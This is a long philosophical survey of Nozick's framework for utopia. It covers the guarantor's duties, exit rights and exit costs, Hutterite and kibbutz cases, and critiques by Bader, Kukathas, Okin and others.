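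Bader argues that preferences about one's own community take priority because a utopia must be best for *each* person in it, so we can count only preferences that could all be satisfied together. If the sect and its neighbours each want to rule the other, at least one of them must be disappointed, but both can have the town they want for themselves. Bader concludes that the ban on conquest follows from the idea of utopia and needs no theory of rights to justify it.

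The line between the two sorts of preference is less clear than this suggests. An aristocrat may want to belong to a community with serfs who stay on his land whether they like it or not. That is a preference about his own community, but it can't be satisfied together with the serfs' preferences. Bader could reply that it is really a preference about other people, but so is a kibbutz member's wish to live among people who share their property. The difference is that some people may be willing to share their property, whereas serfs kept against their will can't be there willingly. The test is therefore whether everyone concerned could agree, which is close to the voluntarism that Mack thought Nozick had brought in.

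Bader's limit also excludes some preferences that aren't imperialistic. Suppose Ben is content with his village and doesn't care how the next village worships, votes or divides its income, but he knows it keeps its animals in misery and wants this to stop. His wish concerns another community, so it doesn't count towards utopia in Bader's sense, though Ben may care about it more than about anything in his own village. He could agree that the framework satisfies the largest set of compatible preferences and still ask why compatibility should matter more than the animals' suffering.

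Bader's reply rebuts the charge that Nozick hid a moral premise in the argument, but it does so by building a lot into the definition of utopia. Someone who thinks the best world is the one most pleasing to God won't accept that it must be the best by each inhabitant's standards. Bader responds that "utopia" is then only a label for whatever that person's theory of the good recommends. He adds that even an objectively best society should surely be one that its members recognize as best. Many believers would accept this condition. Those who don't can accept Bader's definition and still oppose the framework, because it is neutral between views about how to live but not about whether people may impose those views on others.

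A person doesn't have to be a libertarian to accept the framework. In *The Utopian Promise of Private Law*, Dagan uses Nozick's idea of a framework for utopias to explain why private law should uphold self-determination, but rejects the libertarian foundations Nozick gave the idea.

### Taxes, poverty and the survival of communities

A framework that permits every peaceful community may still make some of them impossible to sustain. Wolff's *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* gives an example that favours Nozick. People who want a life of rugged self-sufficiency may be unable to afford it if the state taxes their land to pay for services they don't want. Certain simple ways of living become harder as a state demands more of its citizens.

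A minimal state has to pay for its police and courts. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, argues that its taxes could make communities that produce little surplus unviable. The state must also decide how easy it should be to leave a community, and that decision will affect which communities survive. He concludes that a state "will never be merely a framework", because it offers a way of life of its own and can defend it by force. He thinks Nozick's utopia can be achieved only without a state.

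In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Mark Friedman objects that Kukathas is complaining about actual states, while Nozick describes an ideal one that would do nothing beyond its proper functions. Friedman is right that the bad record of actual states doesn't refute an ideal. But the ideal state must raise money too, and a village that lives without money can't pay a monetary tax. Kukathas's objection therefore seems to hold against the claim that the minimal state is compatible with every peaceful utopia. It gives less support to the claim that anarchy would be better, because a village without a protector may lose more to its neighbours than it would have paid in tax.

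According to Bader, Peter Singer objected in his 1975 review for The New York Review of Books, *The right to be rich or poor*, that Nozick pays too little attention to the historical circumstances in which people make their choices. Someone who grew up poor, or in a society that admires wealth above everything, may choose a community that he would not have chosen otherwise. Bader answers that this criticism assumes some outside standard for judging people's preferences. In Nozick's argument, those preferences are the standard by which we judge institutions, so we can't also judge the preferences themselves.

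That adequately answers the complaint that people want the wrong things, at least if we accept Bader's understanding of utopia. It also commits him to accepting preferences produced by brainwashing, which he recognizes as one of several gaps in the argument. But circumstances also prevent people from getting what they want. Even without a theory of the good, we can say that a labourer who would love to join a farming commune but can't afford the fare is not living in utopia by his own standards.

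Singer, whom Wolff quotes, also asks whether a community that redistributes heavily could survive if its richer members left to keep their money, and whether it could cope if the destitute of harsher communities applied to join. Wolff thinks it could not survive for long if those who left could take their property with them. A community founded on humanity would also find it hard to justify turning poor outsiders away. He predicts that the variety of communities Nozick envisages would in practice give way to something like the capitalism that existed before the welfare state.

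Nozick could reply that if the rich don't want to share, the community has failed to attract willing members, and that nobody is entitled to success. When he wrote, the kibbutzim had survived for decades alongside a market economy, so Wolff's prediction may be too sweeping. But it still matters for existential utopians, whom Nozick regards as his surest supporters. A socialist among them wants a socialist community to exist and to last. If she expects its richer members to leave and its funds to run out, permission to found it gives her only a weak reason to prefer the framework to a state that would tax everyone.

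## What must the central authority enforce on Nozick's own account?

Nozick never lists the guarantor's rules in one place. Some come up when he compares his imagined worlds with the actual one, and others appear near the end of the chapter, among the problems he thinks the framework still has.

### Four differences between the model and the world

Nozick names four ways in which living in actual communities is harder than living in imagined worlds. We can't create the people we would like to live with. Communities interfere with one another. It takes time and money to find out about other communities and move to them. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they won't leave. Nozick doesn't derive a duty for the guarantor from every one of these problems, though each might support one.

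Suppose a commune needs forty members and only thirty people want to join. In Nozick's model, the thirty could imagine ten more into existence, but in the actual world the guarantor could supply them only by making ten people live where they don't want to. Nozick gives the thirty only the freedom to look for more members, and the commune will fail if they can't find them. Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Nozick, accordingly counts the freedom to recruit members among the things that the framework protects. That freedom can't extend everywhere, though, because a community that may control which books circulate among its members may presumably turn missionaries away too.

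Nozick adds in a footnote that permission to try something may be of little use if the rest of society isn't free. In his example, members of some group are allowed to hold a certain job, but the law forbids anyone to teach them the skills they need for it. A communal experiment that nobody has banned can fail for a similar reason. To give experiments a fair chance, the guarantor would therefore have to leave the experimenters alone and also prevent illegitimate prohibitions throughout the society.

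The guarantor's clearest duties concern interference between communities. Actual communities can attack each other as well as draw away each other's members, and Nozick says this creates problems of self-defence and foreign relations and a need for ways to settle disputes. He later makes the guarantor responsible for preventing invasions and settling conflicts that communities can't settle peacefully themselves.

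Nozick gives the central authority no duty to make moving cheaper. Suppose Ben would be better off by 5 in another village, but finding it and moving there would cost him 8. He will stay, and his own village will look stable although he would rather live in the other one. Bader points out that this kind of stability doesn't make a community a utopia, any more than stability enforced by guards does. If the authority must remove the guards for that reason, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also help pay for moves. Bader thinks that whether it should depends on how many people are stuck like Ben, how much better off they would be elsewhere, and what it would cost to free them. Nozick's minimal state can't help in any case, because it may not tax some people to pay for other people's moves.

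Bader mentions other ways people can be trapped in a community. They may fail to coordinate a move that all of them want, lack the willpower to leave, or wrongly believe that a better community wouldn't last. A guarantor that had to free people from all these traps would do much more than a policeman does.

Ignorance is the difference that Nozick connects most directly with enforcement. He says that if some communities want to restrict movement, we have to ask how to institutionalize and enforce freedom of movement. His answer for adults, a right to leave, is incomplete because the right is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anywhere to go. Yet Nozick forbids compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people considering joining a new community, because he considers them paternalistic. The minimal state's ban on fraud would cover some of the lies communities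 tell their members, but a community can keep its members ignorant without lying if it never mentions the outside world.

### What Nozick asserts and what he only raises

The main passage on the central authority comes a few pages before the end of the chapter. Nozick commits himself there, with varying firmness, to four rules:

- No community may invade another or seize its people or its assets.
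- When communities can't settle a conflict peacefully, the guarantor settles it "in some reasonable fashion".
- The guarantor enforces each individual's right to leave a community.
- Children must learn about the range of alternatives in the world.

Nozick says the guarantor's major role, "as I see it", is to enforce the operation of the framework, and he gives the rule against invasion as an example. He gives the right to leave as an example of the guarantor's other tasks, so he doesn't claim that the list is complete. The rule about children is the least definite of the four. Nozick insists that someone must make sure children are informed, but he doesn't say that the guarantor has to do this, and he immediately adds that parents may not want their children to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

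Nozick then raises several problems without solving them. A person who wants to leave may have debts to the community, a family that depends on him or a punishment to serve, and somebody has to decide what he may take with him. Nozick also asks how people would select the authority and keep it to its task. He considers requiring communities to compensate members who object to a change in how the community lives, but withdraws this rule because people can write such a term into the agreement when they join.

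All four rules concern relations between communities or a member's freedom to go elsewhere, so none of them covers a murder inside a community. Elsewhere in the chapter, Nozick says that everyone has rights nobody may violate and boundaries nobody may cross without consent. These must hold within communities too. He also mentions communities that punish their own offenders, but he doesn't explain when the guarantor should step in after a community fails to punish a crime or commits one itself.

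Nozick doesn't assume there are principles that all people of good will would accept and that are precise and complete enough to settle every case, though many utopians hope for them. He therefore doesn't expect politics to wither away. He wants to leave room for improving the details of the framework, which applies the idea of a filter to the guarantor's own rules. Different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and adjust them after seeing how the others worked out, although some common framework would still cover all of them.

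Nozick holds that nobody may ever turn the framework into one that excludes ways of life by force. He asks whether this makes him as rigid as the utopians he criticizes, since it prevents people from choosing a different kind of order. He answers that an individual may give up much of his own freedom, but that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." The rule is also rigid only at a very general level, because people can still live in almost any way they like if they find willing companions.

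### Attackers from outside the framework

Nozick's rule against invasion covers communities that invade one another. The chapter does not discuss hostile powers outside the framework. One could derive a duty of defence from his claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, which has an army, but he asserts that equivalence without proving it.

The argument from utopia gives some support to such a duty. If a neighbouring community conquers a village and imposes its rules, the villagers no longer live in the community they would choose. The same is true if the conquerors come from across the sea. A guarantor that must prevent the first conquest therefore has the same reason to prevent the second.

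Defence against outsiders also raises the question of whether the guarantor may force its communities to pay for it. An army that keeps invaders out protects every village in the territory, including those that refuse to pay, so each village may hope that the others will pay instead. The usual conclusion is that the state must force everyone to contribute. Mack observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* that Nozick nowhere affirms or denies this in the book. Part I does allow people to infringe certain rights if they compensate the victim, which suggests an argument that the state may tax a person if the protection it buys is worth at least as much to him as the money it takes. Mack recalls asking Nozick, probably around 1980, whether he had anticipated such an argument, and Nozick said he hadn't.

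What the central authority must enforce is hard to settle by appeal to utopia alone. Suppose the people of a pacifist village think it wrong to pay for an army. A war tax would rule out their utopia, but if nobody pays, an invader may rule out everyone's. The aim of permitting as many utopias as possible might favour the tax, yet Nozick's case for the framework was supposed to be that it needn't sacrifice any peaceful community to the rest.

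### Does the argument from utopia yield the list?

Nozick ends the chapter with "How dare any state or group of individuals do more. Or less." The "less" is harder to defend because, as Bader argues, the argument from utopia sets an upper limit on the guarantor's duties but no lower limit. Bader adds that if everyone lived in their favourite community, any further restrictions imposed by a larger state would have no effect, because nobody would want to live in a community that broke them. But much the same is true of the rule that protects people who leave, since nobody in a utopia wants to leave. If we kept only the rules needed in a utopia that had already been achieved, we would lose the right of exit as well as the welfare state.

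The rules the guarantor must enforce therefore have to come from what it takes to reach a utopia, or to restore one after people change their minds. This argument supports part of what Nozick wants. If members stay only because guards stop them from leaving, their community isn't the best one by their own standards, so the guarantor has a reason to let them leave. It has a similar reason to prevent conquest. But Bader finds that the argument doesn't rule out several other things, some of them much worse than stopping people from leaving.

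A community of a hundred people doesn't count as a utopia if one of them would rather live somewhere else. It would become one if the other ninety-nine let him go, but also if they killed him, because the definition covers only the people who exist at the time, and all of them would then want to stay. Bader concludes that the argument can't supply a rule against killing the dissatisfied.

We might try to avoid this by continuing to count the victim's preferences after his death. That would add a condition about how the community came to be as it is, which the argument lacks. Nozick's theory of property does have one, since a holding is just only if it came about by just steps. Bader thinks this lets Nozick answer a parallel objection to that theory. But no steps are unjust by the standard of the utopia argument, as long as everyone ends up where he wants to be.

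For the same reason, a community can be a utopia even for people who were forced to enter it. If Ann's family carries her off to a convent and she finds that she likes life there best, the convent is as much a utopia for her as if she had entered voluntarily. According to Bader, even locking her in would matter only once she wanted to leave. He also notes that a person may have to do things against her will in the community she likes best. The argument rules out only coercion that keeps people in the wrong community.

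A community could also succeed by brainwashing everyone who wanted to leave. Bader grants that people would probably prefer to live in a world without brainwashing. But once brainwashed, they don't prefer any other community, and only preferences between communities matter for the argument.

Nozick's point about filters gives him a partial reply to these cases. If communities may kill or brainwash people who want to leave, we can't learn anything about a community from its members' staying. Someone who supports the framework in order to discover which communities are good therefore has a reason to forbid both practices. But this is a strange reason to forbid murder, because it would not apply when we would learn nothing from the victim's departure, for example because everyone already knew why he wanted to leave.

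Mack considers a similar defence of the rule against conquest, based on what people learn by joining and leaving communities voluntarily. He then asks whether unrestricted competition would be more informative, since war would show which communities can defend themselves, and we would surely want to know that. He answers that the framework provides this information too, because people who reject conquest have to discover how to cooperate to keep conquerors out. This explains why peaceful communities would want a guarantor, but it gives a conqueror little reason to accept one, especially if he thinks he already knows how everybody should live.

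### Rules that need a theory of rights

A rule against killing must therefore come from a theory of rights, even though Nozick wanted this chapter to do without one. Earlier in the book he treats rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do to a person whatever good it might bring about. In the passages Mack discusses, Nozick defends them by appealing to the fact that we lead separate lives. I may choose to have a painful operation because I will be healthier afterwards. But if others sacrifice me for their own benefit, I suffer the loss and they receive the gain, and there is no larger being who experiences both.

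Mack points out that Nozick needs two claims here and doesn't distinguish them. One is that a benefit to others can't outweigh or make up for a loss to me. The other is that people *wrong* me if they impose the loss. The second doesn't follow from the first, because if we can't balance benefits and losses across different lives, we might conclude only that nobody can justify the sacrifice by adding up the benefits. Still, most people who reject Nozick's views on taxation would accept that it is wrong to kill someone for wanting to move, so a guarantor doesn't need his whole theory to forbid it.

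The rule about assets is harder to borrow. Suppose one village has fished a lake for generations, and another begins to drain it for farmland. The second village may have seized an asset, or it may have used something nobody owned. Each village is free to define property for its own members, but those definitions don't settle a dispute between villages. The argument from utopia can't settle it either because, as Bader objected, it contains no account of property.

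Even a reader who accepts Nozick's rights would have to add a good deal to his theory of ownership before the guarantor could recognize a seizure. Mack complains that Nozick never states the principles of just acquisition and transfer on which the theory rests. Nozick jokes about whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the ocean comes to own the ocean, but he doesn't explain what would make someone its owner. He also recognizes that murder, plunder and enslavement lie behind a great many existing holdings. If the guarantor protected whatever each community held when the guarantor took over, it would be protecting some thieves against their victims.

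The two arguments conflict on the right to leave. Under Nozick's theory of rights, people who had signed a contract to stay in a community would have to stay, but under the argument from utopia, they could leave if they came to prefer another community.

The duty to inform children fits better with Nozick's argument from utopia than with his theory of rights. His basic rights are negative. They forbid people to do certain things to others but don't require them to provide anything, so it would be hard to derive a claim to be taught about distant communities from them. The argument from utopia supports the duty more simply, because people can't find the community they would like best if they have never heard of it. But this reason applies to adults as well, and it would support the compulsory information programmes that Nozick rejects. Perhaps he thinks that adults who join a closed community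 have accepted ignorance along with its other rules, while children born there have accepted nothing. He doesn't say so, and the explanation wouldn't cover adults who grew up in ignorance.

Having a right is also different from being entitled to have someone enforce it. According to *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, a right for Nozick is a duty that others owe to the person who holds it, and it may sometimes be wrong to enforce that duty. The evidence for this interpretation is slight, consisting of one passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and a later definition of a right as something for which one can "demand or enforce compliance", where demanding need not involve force. If the interpretation is correct, though, a complete account of people's rights would not be enough to determine what the guarantor may do.

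### The ethics of respect

In his last book, *Invariances* (2001), Nozick returned to the question of what societies may enforce. He describes several levels of ethics, the most basic being the "ethics of respect". According to a passage quoted in David Gordon's review *A Substitute for Knowing* (The Mises Review, 2001), this level requires people to respect one another's lives and autonomy, forbids murder and enslavement, and limits interference with people's choices. The higher levels call for things like helping others, love and the pursuit of spiritual ideals. Nozick believes that every society should make only the ethics of respect mandatory and leave each person free to decide about the rest.

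Nozick presents this as the position he took in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Many readers thought he had since abandoned libertarianism, but in a 2001 interview cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the rumours "much exaggerated".

The ethics of respect fills most of the gaps that Bader found. It forbids killing the dissatisfied, and its emphasis on autonomy would presumably rule out kidnapping and brainwashing, but it doesn't settle who owns the lake. It also seems at first to be stricter than the framework, because it allows no society to demand more than respect, while the framework allows a kibbutz to require its members to share their income. The two books are consistent if "society" means the common order and not each community within it, or if the members' agreement to share makes the requirement permissible.

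In *Invariances* Nozick gives these rules a new basis. He thinks ethics evolved because it enables people to cooperate for mutual benefit, and from this he derives what he calls the core principle of ethics. A group should extend cooperation to another group if doing so benefits the others and leaves its own members no worse off. A group need not make its own members worse off to cooperate with a group it has no dealings with. Because the principle is about groups, it applies naturally to communities, and it would let a secluded community remain secluded.

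Sanchez (2011), in *A Postscript on Nozick*, argues that the core principle may allow more than Nozick's earlier list of rights did. Suppose a rich community spends 10 on schools in a poor one, whose people then become better trading partners and bring the rich community gains of 15. Both communities are better off. But if each rich person waits for the others to pay, the rich community might not build the schools without compulsion. A compulsory transfer could then be part of cooperation for mutual benefit, although Nozick's earlier theory would have condemned it. Sanchez argues only that people could reasonably disagree about whether any actual transfer works like this, which makes the ethics of respect a less definite limit than it appears.

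Gordon's objection threatens the rule against invasion itself. Cooperation may well have helped our ancestors, but so might living in a close-knit group that preyed on its neighbours. In The Mises Review, Gordon asks why ethics shouldn't then include a rule in favour of attacking strangers. He expects Nozick to reply that such a rule can't be generalized in the way objective ethics requires, but thinks Nozick would still have to show this. The objection is serious because a guarantor is needed precisely where groups treat their own members well and outsiders badly.

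Gordon also asks whether the limit on coercion belongs to the ethics of respect or is only Nozick's personal ideal. If it belongs to the ethics of respect, the guarantor may stop a community from forcing unwilling members to give to charity; otherwise, it may not. Sanchez notes that Nozick's wording is ambiguous, since his statement that a society "may attempt" to make the higher levels mandatory could be a permission or a prediction. Nozick's best answer is probably that forced charity interferes with members' choices and so already conflicts with the ethics of respect, unless they agreed to it when they joined.

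That answer does not cover members who never joined, such as children. The rule Gordon quotes is about respecting "another (adult) person's life and autonomy", so a guarantor that enforced only that rule would have no rule about children.

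## When is a person free to leave a community?

Nozick wants the guarantor to enforce each person's right to leave a community, but that right can mean several things. At a minimum, nobody may physically stop a member from leaving. The right could also allow her to leave without repaying the cost of her schooling, take a share of the community's property, bring her children, and be assured that another community will accept her. An *exit right* is an enforceable claim to leave. An *exit cost* is whatever a person loses by leaving, including property, family, skills and standing. A community can respect the exit right and still make the exit cost so high that nobody leaves.

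Nozick recognizes the difficulty, but about the hard cases he raises he concludes only that the principles "will be complicated ones".

### Debts, families and punishments

A community may have paid for a person's education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills there. Suppose a village spends 60,000 on Ann's medical training and she promises to work there for ten years, but she leaves after four. The village could ask for the part of the cost that she hasn't worked off, which is 36,000. Or it could ask for what it loses by her leaving. If an outside doctor costs 50,000 a year more than Ann did, the loss over six years is 300,000. Both are familiar ways to compensate for a broken promise, but Ann might be able to borrow 36,000, while she may never be able to raise 300,000. A guarantor that enforced the larger debt would in practice keep her there, even though she was legally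 free to leave. If it enforced only the smaller one, villages would have less reason to pay for anyone's training.

Nozick's case is easier than many real ones because it involves an explicit agreement. A village that taught Ben to read when he was six has no agreement with him. It would be strange to charge him at eighteen for lessons he never asked for, even though the village may have spent more on him than on Ann.

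Some people would abandon family obligations by leaving. The guarantor can collect money for a parent's children wherever he lives, but it can't make him look after them from a distance. Nozick doesn't mention custody, which may matter more. If the community's own law decides who keeps the children, the community can always award them to the parent who stays, and few parents will leave on those terms. If the guarantor decides, it needs some view of what is good for a child, which is the sort of question the framework was supposed to leave to communities.

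Someone may also want to leave because the community is about to punish him. If he may always go, a community can punish only people who prefer the punishment to exile. That might be enough for a monastery, because a monk who values his life there will do his penance, but a murderer would leave before his trial. If the guarantor must instead return anyone whom a community accuses, a village can make leaving an offence, which would end the right to leave. States face a similar problem with extradition, and they commonly hand people over only for acts that are crimes in both countries. A guarantor could likewise return people accused of violence or theft and let everyone else go. Someone willing to leave would then face nothing worse than expulsion for heresy or adultery.

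### What may a leaver take with him?

Nozick raises this question but doesn't answer it. Canadian courts have had to decide it for the Hutterites, a Christian group whose members live in farming colonies and own their property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), men expelled from a Manitoba colony after joining another church claimed a share of the colony's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion and that a church can't make rules that deprive its members of that freedom.

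*Hofer v. Hofer* concerned expelled members, but a Hutterite who leaves voluntarily also loses his home and gets no share of the colony's property. A later judgment quoted in Alexi's *the colony is entitled to a call for expulsion* follows *Hofer* in holding that people whose membership has validly ended have no right to continue living in the colony. Canadian tax law treats the common property similarly. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), which concerned colonies whose trustees received all the income for the common benefit, the Court of Appeal held that members owed tax on the subsistence they received but not on a share of the profits.

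A colony can defend these terms. Its members knew them when they joined, and a farm that had to pay out a share whenever somebody left might have to sell its land. But a man who leaves at fifty, after thirty years of work there, will have no savings and no house. If he grew up in the colony, he agreed to the terms when he had hardly seen any others.

Expulsion can also draw the guarantor into a community's affairs. Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) reported that Hutterite elders had expelled a man named Hofer and several of his relatives, who refused to go. After months of wrangling, the pacifist church took the unprecedented step of asking a secular court to enforce the expulsion. The court upheld it. While awaiting an appeal, the family could stay in the colony but had to keep away from several buildings, including the dining hall.

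The dispute reached the Supreme Court of Canada as *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992). The judgment records that the colony's lawyers had written to Hofer and two others telling them to leave before the church's own higher court was due to meet. Alexi's *the courts may not intervene in religious matters* summarizes the ruling as holding that judges may not decide purely doctrinal questions but will step in when property or civil rights are at stake. The Court sided with the family because the colony had not given proper notice, but it didn't deny that a colony may expel people. A guarantor that lends its police to a community will probably still want to know whether the community followed a fair procedure, and for that it needs some standard of fairness.

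Shared property can also hold a community together. The economist Ran Abramitzky followed members of Israeli kibbutzim between the censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found that the more educated and skilled were more likely to leave, as one would expect if they could earn more elsewhere. He also found that kibbutzim that remained wealthier after the financial crisis of the 1980s were more likely to keep equal sharing. He argues that communal property locked members in, because anyone who left had to give up its benefits.

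Suppose four members of a kibbutz produce 14, 10, 8 and 8 a year, and each could earn the same amount outside. They share the total equally, so each gets 10. Each also gets housing and services worth 5, which anyone who leaves loses. The most productive member has 15 if she stays and 14 if she goes, so she stays. If a crisis cuts the value of the housing and services to 1, she has only 11 inside and leaves for 14. The other three now produce 26, which gives each about 8.7, or 9.7 with the services. The member who can earn 10 elsewhere therefore leaves too. The last two each have 9 if they stay and 8 if they go, so they stay and the kibbutz survives with half its members.

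If members could have taken their share of the property with them, the most productive member would have left before any crisis, since she would have had 14 outside plus the value of her share. This supports Wolff's prediction that a community of equals couldn't last long if its richer members could withdraw their property. The property rule therefore partly determines whether such communities can exist. A modest leaving grant might help a poor member start again without tempting a prosperous one to leave, though somebody would have to set the amount.

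### Communities that change around their members

People who dislike a community's rules needn't live there, but Nozick admits that this is a better answer to someone deciding whether to join than to someone who has spent much of his life there and then sees it turn into something else. For a long-standing member, a new rule is much like a new national law. Nozick adds that friends of liberty never thought America's existence as an alternative made Czarist Russia's practices legitimate.

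Nozick considers and then drops a rule that would have compensated members who objected whenever their community moved away from a structure that the wider society preferred. The rule is unnecessary because people can specify whatever structure they like in a contract when they join. A member who receives compensation may use it to pay for leaving.

A promise to compensate anyone who objects to a change could work well for adults who join a new community. Suppose a village of a hundred people has promised 20 to each objector, and it proposes to replace its private kitchens with a dining hall. If ten people object, the other ninety must pay them 200, or about 2.2 each. They will go ahead only if the dining hall is worth that much to them, so they can't inflict large losses on a few people for a trivial benefit. But anyone can collect 20 by pretending to object. If fifty people do, each of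 the others must pay 20, and the village may drop a plan that nearly everybody wanted. It could pay only those who leave, but then an old man who objects and wants to stay near his friends would get nothing.

A contract also protects only people who thought of the danger when they signed it. People born in the community never had the chance to bargain, and a sought-after community can turn away anyone who insists on a compensation clause. Nozick would say that nobody has a right to join on his own terms. That is consistent, but it means the members who most need compensation may have no contract that provides it.

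### Contracts to stay

Contracts can protect people who want to leave, but they can also bind people to stay. Nozick believes a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. He notes that other writers disagree. John Stuart Mill, for instance, argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free to give up his freedom. Nozick adds that the system would also let someone bind himself permanently never to make such a contract. He considers the possibility that everyone will contract out of the framework. Because people can't bind their children, the framework would then operate again when the next generation comes of age.

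Under the argument from utopia, a contract to stay in a community does not limit a person's right to leave. Bader traces this argument's conflict with Nozick's theory of rights to two different ideas of coercion. In the theory of rights, force is coercion only if it wrongs somebody, so if Ann agreed to stay for life and later wants to leave, the community may hold her to her word. In the argument from utopia, any force that keeps her in a community she no longer prefers is coercion, whatever she promised. Bader concludes that this argument makes breaking the contract necessary as well as permissible, and that the exit right it supports is "entirely unrestricted".

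Unrestricted exit might rule out some utopias, though. Suppose Ann wants to enter a religious order precisely because nobody, including herself, can go back on the vows. If the guarantor will release anyone who asks, no such order can exist, so protecting Ann's freedom to leave later denies her the community she most wants now. Bader might reply that her wish is partly about what *other* people may do, and that the framework needn't satisfy wishes of that kind. But she also wants to bind herself, and that wish seems to be as much about her own life as any could be.

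Under common law, a singer who walks out of an engagement may have to pay for the loss, but a judge won't order her to sing. If the guarantor treated contracts to stay in a community the same way, Ann could always leave, but she would owe money for breaking her promise. People could no longer make unbreakable vows, but contracts would still serve much of their purpose. The problem of the doctor would return, however, because a large enough debt would in practice keep Ann from leaving.

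### Is freedom to leave enough?

Political theorists began to discuss exit rights seriously when they debated how liberal states should treat religious and ethnic minorities. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, finds a wide consensus that members of an oppressive group must be able to leave it, even among theorists who disagree about why culture matters. Bhikhu Parekh thinks people's cultures form their identities. Will Kymlicka thinks cultures are valuable because they give people a range of meaningful options, and that liberals should reject restrictions that groups place on their own members. Both support a right of exit, but neither makes it central to his theory.

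Chandran Kukathas, the political theorist who argued that Nozick's utopia needs no state, holds in *The liberal archipelago* (2003) that freedom of association is the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the title pictures society as a sea and its associations as islands. People may create islands and move between them. Each association makes its own rules and enforces them on its members, who can comply, leave or face exclusion. According to Fagan, Kukathas regards the right to leave as inalienable and as the individual's *only* fundamental right. Any other rights derive from it or come from the community.

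Kukathas's position is stricter than Nozick's about leaving, because if the right to leave is inalienable, nobody can sell it and a slavery contract is void. It is looser about other rights, since Kukathas leaves nearly everything that happens within a community to its members, whereas Nozick gives everyone rights that no community may violate without their consent.

Kukathas asks so little because people disagree about the value of personal autonomy. If the state required every community to raise independent-minded members, it would be imposing the ideal of some groups on the rest. He adds that even people who prize autonomy do much of what they cherish on a whim or by accident. A person doesn't have to be especially reflective to want to leave, and if she wants to, nobody may stop her. He doesn't claim that the results will always be attractive. His earlier article *Can a Liberal Society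 Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001) describes how a belief in individual freedom can lead to two different kinds of society, neither of them necessarily acceptable from the standpoint of liberty.

According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas thinks that a group doesn't infringe the liberty of women in it who don't accept its restrictions on them, so long as they may freely leave.

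The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued against this view in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She thinks that a right to leave protects people only if they can realistically use it, and that in many groups girls and women are much less able to do so than men. Their families may give them less schooling, marry them off young, and raise them to believe that women should obey. So the members with the strongest reasons to leave may also be the least able to. This weakens their position even if they stay, because leaders have little need to listen to people they know can't leave.

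Fagan likewise distinguishes having a right of exit from being able to exercise it. He argues that the usual view assumes everyone is about equally able to question the culture they grew up in and act against it. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's concern for conscience but conclude that the absence of force isn't enough and that people must also have the capabilities they need to leave. Leaving can also make things worse for the person it was meant to help. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) warns of further financial and emotional distress for vulnerable members when the proposed solution is to let them make the choice.

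A defender of Kukathas can reply that someone who would lose a lot by leaving is still free to leave. A man who would lose his salary by resigning is free to resign, and we don't usually call him his employer's captive. This seems right about the word "free", but the cases differ because the employer didn't keep the man illiterate so that he would have no other job to go to. If a community deliberately makes its members unable to live anywhere else, it achieves what a guard at the gate would achieve, and someone who objects to the guard because he keeps people in the wrong community should object to this as well.

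Parekh's *Varied Moral World* offers a different reply, aimed at Okin's broader criticism of group rights. He takes her to think that minorities should generally have such rights only after they have reformed their own practices, and he finds this impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. Outsiders can also misread those practices. Some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands chose to wear the headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. French feminists saw only subordination and missed these reasons. Parekh's example gives the guarantor good reason to be careful when deciding who is trapped. It has less force against Okin's point about exit, because these girls were at school and could see how other people lived.

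No guarantor can remove all the burdens of leaving a community. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with a letter written in 1899 by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman who longed to escape the strict customs of her country. She believed she could break with the old traditions, but her love for her parents held her back. Even if a guarantor had paid for her journey and schooling, she might still have stayed. Similarly, if Ann's parents refuse to speak to her after she leaves, the guarantor can't order them to love her, and ordering them to invite her to dinner would violate their own freedom of association.

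It therefore makes sense to ask what causes each hardship of leaving. The guarantor can forbid a community to confiscate a leaver's savings or withhold her papers. Her grief at parting from her family comes from her attachment to them, so there is nothing for the guarantor to forbid. Organized shunning is harder to classify. Each neighbour is free to decide whom to talk to, but a leader who threatens to expel anyone who talks to someone who has left is using those decisions to punish her.

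### Children and the knowledge of alternatives

The consent that justifies a strict community is missing for the children who grow up there. According to an article in Boston Review, Okin is right that the ability to leave a religious order is crucial, but it won't be sufficient for girls raised to accept a subordinate place. Nozick requires only that children somehow learn of the alternatives in the world.

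The best-known legal case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and three Amish fathers refused to send theirs after the eighth grade. A court fined each father five dollars. The parents believed that high school would draw their children into a worldly life and endanger their salvation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the parents on grounds of religious freedom and accepted that the practical training Amish teenagers received at home prepared them well for life in an Amish community. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's without asking most of the children what they wanted. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish tradition.

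Nozick's rule that children must be informed wouldn't have decided the case. Amish children know that there are towns where people drive cars, so the community might satisfy the rule even if its children lack the education to earn a living there. A rule that children must be *able* to leave would demand much more, and the two extra years of school in dispute would be only a small part of what it required.

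The guarantor cannot easily give children the ability to leave without changing the community. The subjects that would help an Amish girl become a nurse are taught in places where she will meet people who live differently, and some of what she learns there will make her want to leave. This is why the parents objected. Even if nobody forbids it to exist, a community that loses most of its children in each generation will disappear unless it attracts converts.

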